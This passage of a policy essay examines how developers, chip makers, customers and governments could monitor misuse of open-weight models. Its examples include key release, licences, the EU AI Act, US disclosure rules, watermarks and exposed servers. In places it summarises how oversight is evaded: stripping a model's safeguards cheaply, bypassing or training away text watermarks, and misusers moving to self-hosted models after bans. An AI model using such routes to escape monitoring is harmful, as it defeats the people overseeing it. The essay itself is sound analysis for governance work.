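NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 and for which it kept spare keys. NVIDIA says researchers found fundamental flaws in the design. The best-known flaw helped users escape surveillance. In 1994 Matt Blaze, later one of the fourteen critics of client-side scanning, showed that a user could forge the data field that gave the government access. A 16-bit checksum protected the field, so there were only 65,536 possibilities to try. Compulsory monitoring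 hardware can therefore lose its users' trust and still fail to monitor the people it was meant to catch.

NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument, since it wants to sell chips in both countries. Its point about a single control over millions of devices is still a good one, though it would be a much stronger objection to GPUs that refuse uncertified models than to monitoring that a deployer has agreed to. NVIDIA accepts optional software for monitoring and diagnostics if customers know about it and consent.

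Key release falls somewhere between the two. The customer knows about the arrangement and has signed a contract, and the developer can disable only its own model, not the GPU. But a developer that can refuse the next key has something like the dealer's remote control.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that buyers worry about being cut off even when the vendor is from their own country. A contract could require the developer to give several months' notice before withholding a key, except in defined emergencies. This would protect a bank from a sudden political decision, but it would also let a misuser keep using the model for those months unless the emergency exception applied. Plain open weights need no key, so a deployer that fears being cut off may prefer them even if the encrypted model is better.

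## Who could require reporting, and what can be seen without it

A deployer that runs plain open weights loses nothing by leaving out the reporting software, so someone else would have to require it. The developer could try through the model's licence, a customer through a contract, a chip maker through the design of its products, and a government through the law.

### Licence terms

A developer could use its licence to require deployers to report a monthly count of alarms. Some current licences impose almost no conditions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI released GLM-5.3 Flash, a model with 320 billion parameters, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the work if they keep the copyright notice.

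Other developers place extra requirements on large companies. Meta's licences for its Llama models require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission. In a report published on 20 November, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) say that new licences for Chinese open-weight models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer could ask for usage reports in those negotiations, because it would know who the user was and could refuse permission.

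With everyone else, the developer would not know who had failed to report, since a missing report looks the same as no deployment. Even a well-known product's origins can stay unknown for a while. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

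Some deployers might never see a licence clause that requires reporting. Tse and colleagues note that people who upload modified copies of a model do not reliably keep its use restrictions. Fraudsters would ignore the clause, and a developer that discovered a deployer had not reported its monthly figure might have to sue in a foreign court.

### GLM-5.3 before and after release

A developer has more control over a model while it restricts who can use it. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI announced on 14 August 2026 that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company had trained it for this work by letting it practise in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5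 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

When only selected security partners had access, Z.AI could have required them to log every prompt, and could have cut off any partner that refused. But it had vetted these partners, so they were among the people least likely to misuse the model.

Z.AI acknowledged that it would lose control over how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Removing a model's safeguards can be cheap. Bot Mutiny reports that testers in the House investigation spent an estimated $4,400 to reduce the refusal rate of the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the Chinese company behind Z.AI, from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

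OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict access to their models with the strongest hacking abilities, but they don't release the weights, and organisations must stay registered to use the models. Z.AI can still monitor customers of its own API, but a customer who objects can download the model instead.

The two-week delay may still have helped defenders. Z.AI says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Software maintainers who hear about such flaws before a model's release can fix some of them before attackers can use it.

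### Contracts with customers and hosts

A customer can refuse to buy from a supplier that won't disclose which models it uses. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the House report's 12 recommendations. They include a standard for documenting where models come from, a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, and an AI bill of materials, which would list the models and other AI components in a product.

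A contract can require reporting from a company that has no dealings with the model's developer. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. A government agency that bought services from such a company could still ask for a monthly alarm count, and it would know immediately if the company refused.

An incomplete answer would be harder to notice. DoorDash reported 25 families of Chinese models in "non-trivial" use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. A dishonest employee could run a small model for much less. Federal agencies would also have to check their own systems. A US government website used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report.

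Hosting companies can set conditions too. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through approved US-based service providers. Its customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen include an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. The service provider could require misuse monitoring in its contract with Airbnb, but could no longer do so if Airbnb moved the model to its own machines. A person who runs a model at home and sells nothing may have no such contract.

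### Chip makers

A chip maker could require reporting from someone who runs a model on their own hardware by selling only processors that run signed software. It would not have to look for people who refused to report, because the processors would not run their software.

If the chip maker merely asked owners to send reports, it would need to know who they were. Resellers make this difficult, and smugglers make it harder. Reuters mentions cases of people smuggling NVIDIA's AI chips into China. Neither approach would affect someone who used older chips or bought from a competitor.

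### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act regulates companies that supply AI and companies that use it, but it requires much more of the suppliers. Under the Act, a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name is a provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning that it is as capable as the most advanced models and could do harm across the EU. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

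The EU AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires providers to document their models for the authorities and for companies that build on them. Providers are exempt from this requirement if they release a model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and publish its weights, architecture and information on its use. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

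| Who | Main duties | Duty to report local use |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of an exempt open-source model | Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | None |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk, open or closed | Document and evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Serious incidents only |
| Company that makes a very large modification to a model | Document the changes and the new training data | None for the modification itself |
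| Deployer of a high-risk AI system | Monitor the system, keep logs and report serious incidents | Serious incidents and certain risks, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| Other local deployers | No general duty to monitor for misuse | None |

The exemption might even discourage developers from asking for reports. A licence that required users to send in monthly figures might no longer count as free and open-source, and the developer would then lose the exemption and have to produce the documentation. Developers of models with systemic risk don't get the exemption, so they could add such a clause more easily.

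Someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Removing the safeguards in the earlier example cost $4,400. If GPU time costs $2 an hour and a GPU performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, that would buy 2,200 hours, or about 8 × 10²¹ operations, roughly one four-hundredth of the threshold. A person who removed a model's safeguards and published the result would therefore usually have none of a provider's duties.

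The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring reports from local deployers in its rules on high-risk systems. These include AI for uses such as hiring or credit scoring, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must monitor these systems and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* page.

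A hospital that used an open-weight model in a diagnostic device might therefore have to report a malfunction that injured a patient, but it would not have to send anyone the logs routinely. The same hospital's general writing assistant would probably not be high-risk, even if an employee used it to write scam emails. A criminal's phishing server would not normally be high-risk either, and even if it were, its owner would be unlikely to report it.

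### The Code of Practice and the Commission's powers

Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warn that hundreds of models could exceed the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years.

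Companies that sign the code promise to keep assessing a model's risks after release and to take account of serious incidents. The code acknowledges that information about the events leading up to an incident is often scattered, and may be lost or overwritten by the time the provider hears about it. This is a particular problem when a model runs locally. The code mentions agreements to share information with licensees and companies that modify a model. A provider could use such agreements to collect alarm counts from its largest known users, but the code does not require every deployer to sign one.

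Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models by fining providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's *Article 93* page says it can also ask a provider to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability, or withdraw or recall it.

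These powers apply to providers, who are fairly easy to find. If a company put a very large model on a public website without notifying the Commission, officials could see the model and ask why. A recall could make the company remove its official download, but it wouldn't remove other people's copies. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build products on a model complain about its provider, but it isn't a way for the provider to learn about misuse.

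### Disclosure in the United States and guidance in China

The House committees found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely but that much of this use is hard to track. Users can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The committees investigated for seven months and requested documents and briefings from three companies. A government can obtain detailed answers this way, but only from companies it already suspects of using the models.

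Reuters reports that the Trump administration is considering a broader measure that would require companies to state on their websites which Chinese models they use. Officials at the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed the measure, but it isn't clear whether the administration will adopt it. The rule would reveal which Chinese models a company uses, but not how people use them. Its purpose is to discourage dependence on China, so a company running only American open-weight models would have nothing to disclose.

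Journalists, employees or competitors might notice if a large company left a model off its website. They would have more trouble noticing a modified model that runs only on a company's own servers. Outsiders know that Thomson Reuters uses a "substantially retrained" version of Qwen entirely within its own infrastructure because the company told Reuters, the news agency it owns, in answer to a question.

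China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) updated its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, under the framework, model providers and open-source communities should agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and security responsibilities that come with a downloaded model, and specify prohibited uses. Anyone can check whether a model's download page carries these warnings. None of these measures would require deployers to report how they use the model.

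### Misuse of similar hosted models

Without reports from local deployers, developers can look at how people misuse similar models on hosted services. If a host catches fraudsters using a new trick, people running comparable models locally may be trying it too. Hosts can see a great deal of activity on their own services. The three most popular models on the marketplace OpenRouter in October 2026, measured by tokens processed, were Chinese.

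People who misuse hosted models differ from those who misuse models on their own hardware. Bianco describes state-sponsored groups that moved to models they host themselves after a ban, which suggests that companies offering hosted models may no longer be able to observe the most determined misusers. Developers can therefore use hosted cases to learn which methods to look for, but not to estimate reliably how common local misuse is.

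### Download sites and public copies

Download figures at least cover models that people intend to run themselves. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year on the leading site for open models, according to the House report. Their share of use could be different, because a company might download a model once and copy it to 1,000 servers, while an automated testing system might download the same model every day and never use it for real work.

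Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and ModelScope can control access to models as well as count downloads. Tse and colleagues see them as the natural place to do this once a developer has published the weights. A platform could check who wants to download a dangerous model, or remove a copy whose publisher has stripped out the safeguards. As with controlled download, the platform would learn who had downloaded the model but not what they did with it.

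Researchers can also look for criminals who advertise AI services. *The Fragility of Trigger-Tag Mechanisms for Misuse Detection in Open-Weight LLMs* (Aremu, Baser and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Lin and colleagues that found 212 malicious AI services on underground marketplaces and public hosting platforms. Of the publicly accessible services, 80 could write phishing emails. Some of the services ran on open-weight models without safeguards, and others used public APIs. The count leaves out groups that run a model only for their own use.

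### Incident reports

Investigators sometimes identify the model after an attack. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees describe breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reports.

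Such cases give developers evidence of real harm, which a download count can't provide. But they are discovered only after the attack, and only if the attacker leaves enough traces. A bank might notice a break-in and never find out that the attacker had used a model. A victim of a well-written scam email would have even less evidence that a model was involved.

### Provenance and watermarks

If investigators obtain a suspicious model, they may be able to identify the published model it came from. Fine-tuning often leaves much of the original recognisable, and some developers hide a watermark in the weights. The UK AI Security Institute compares these methods to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, because they can be useful even though a determined person can get around them. It thinks the main obstacle to wider use is building them into the sites that distribute models.

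However, investigators need something to compare. They have no access to a private model on a fraudster's disk, and they may not be able to identify it from its answers alone. For example, GLM-5.3 Flash became popular on OpenRouter under the name Ox Alpha before Z.AI confirmed its identity.

Developers can also watermark the text a model writes. In one common method, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary in half, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose words from one half. A 200-word text without the watermark would contain about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of about seven. If a text of that length contained 140, someone with the key could be almost certain that it was watermarked.

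The software that runs the model adds this kind of watermark as the text is generated, so a local deployer can avoid it by using other software. Developers can instead train the watermark into the weights, but further training can remove it. The UK AI Security Institute still finds watermarks useful for studying how AI-generated content spreads, since many people don't bother to remove them. A social media company could use such a watermark to tell which model generated a post, but not who ran the model or whether the post was part of a fraud. Aremu and colleagues found that markers built into a model's weights specifically to reveal misuse are also fragile.

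### Servers exposed to the internet

Some local servers are visible from the public internet. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, accepts requests only from its own machine by default, but owners who change this setting can accidentally open the server to the whole internet. Researchers can then find it by scanning internet addresses and retrieve a list of its installed models.

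In September 2025 Cisco reported just over 1,100 exposed Ollama servers, about a fifth of which had models ready to use. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 in 130 countries. The second count was much larger partly because the researchers scanned for 293 days and added up every address they saw. Home internet connections often change address, so the researchers may have counted some machines more than once.

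Neither figure measures how many people run models locally, because scans don't detect properly configured servers. A hospital's server should be behind a firewall, and a competent criminal's would be too. The scans mostly find careless deployers, whose servers strangers may be able to use for free. Researchers can't see earlier users' prompts, but they can ask the internet provider to warn the server's owner, which could prevent some misuse without any reporting software.

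### The UK AI Security Institute's ratings

In August 2025, technical researchers at the UK AI Security Institute rated the available ways to monitor and reduce the risks of open-weight models, and described the ratings as their best guesses. They considered filtering dangerous material out of the training data and giving auditors full access to the model to be among the most important techniques. Developers can do both before they release a model.

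Filtering is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge. In research by the institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, it was more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful retraining as defences that developers add later. A few dozen training examples can undo many of those defences within minutes. But Tse and colleagues point out that a user can still give the model the missing information in a prompt. Filtering would also do little against scam emails, which mostly require ordinary writing skill.

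In a full-access audit, testers retrain the model to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. If the result is too dangerous, the developer can keep the weights private and offer the model only as a hosted service, where it can still monitor use.
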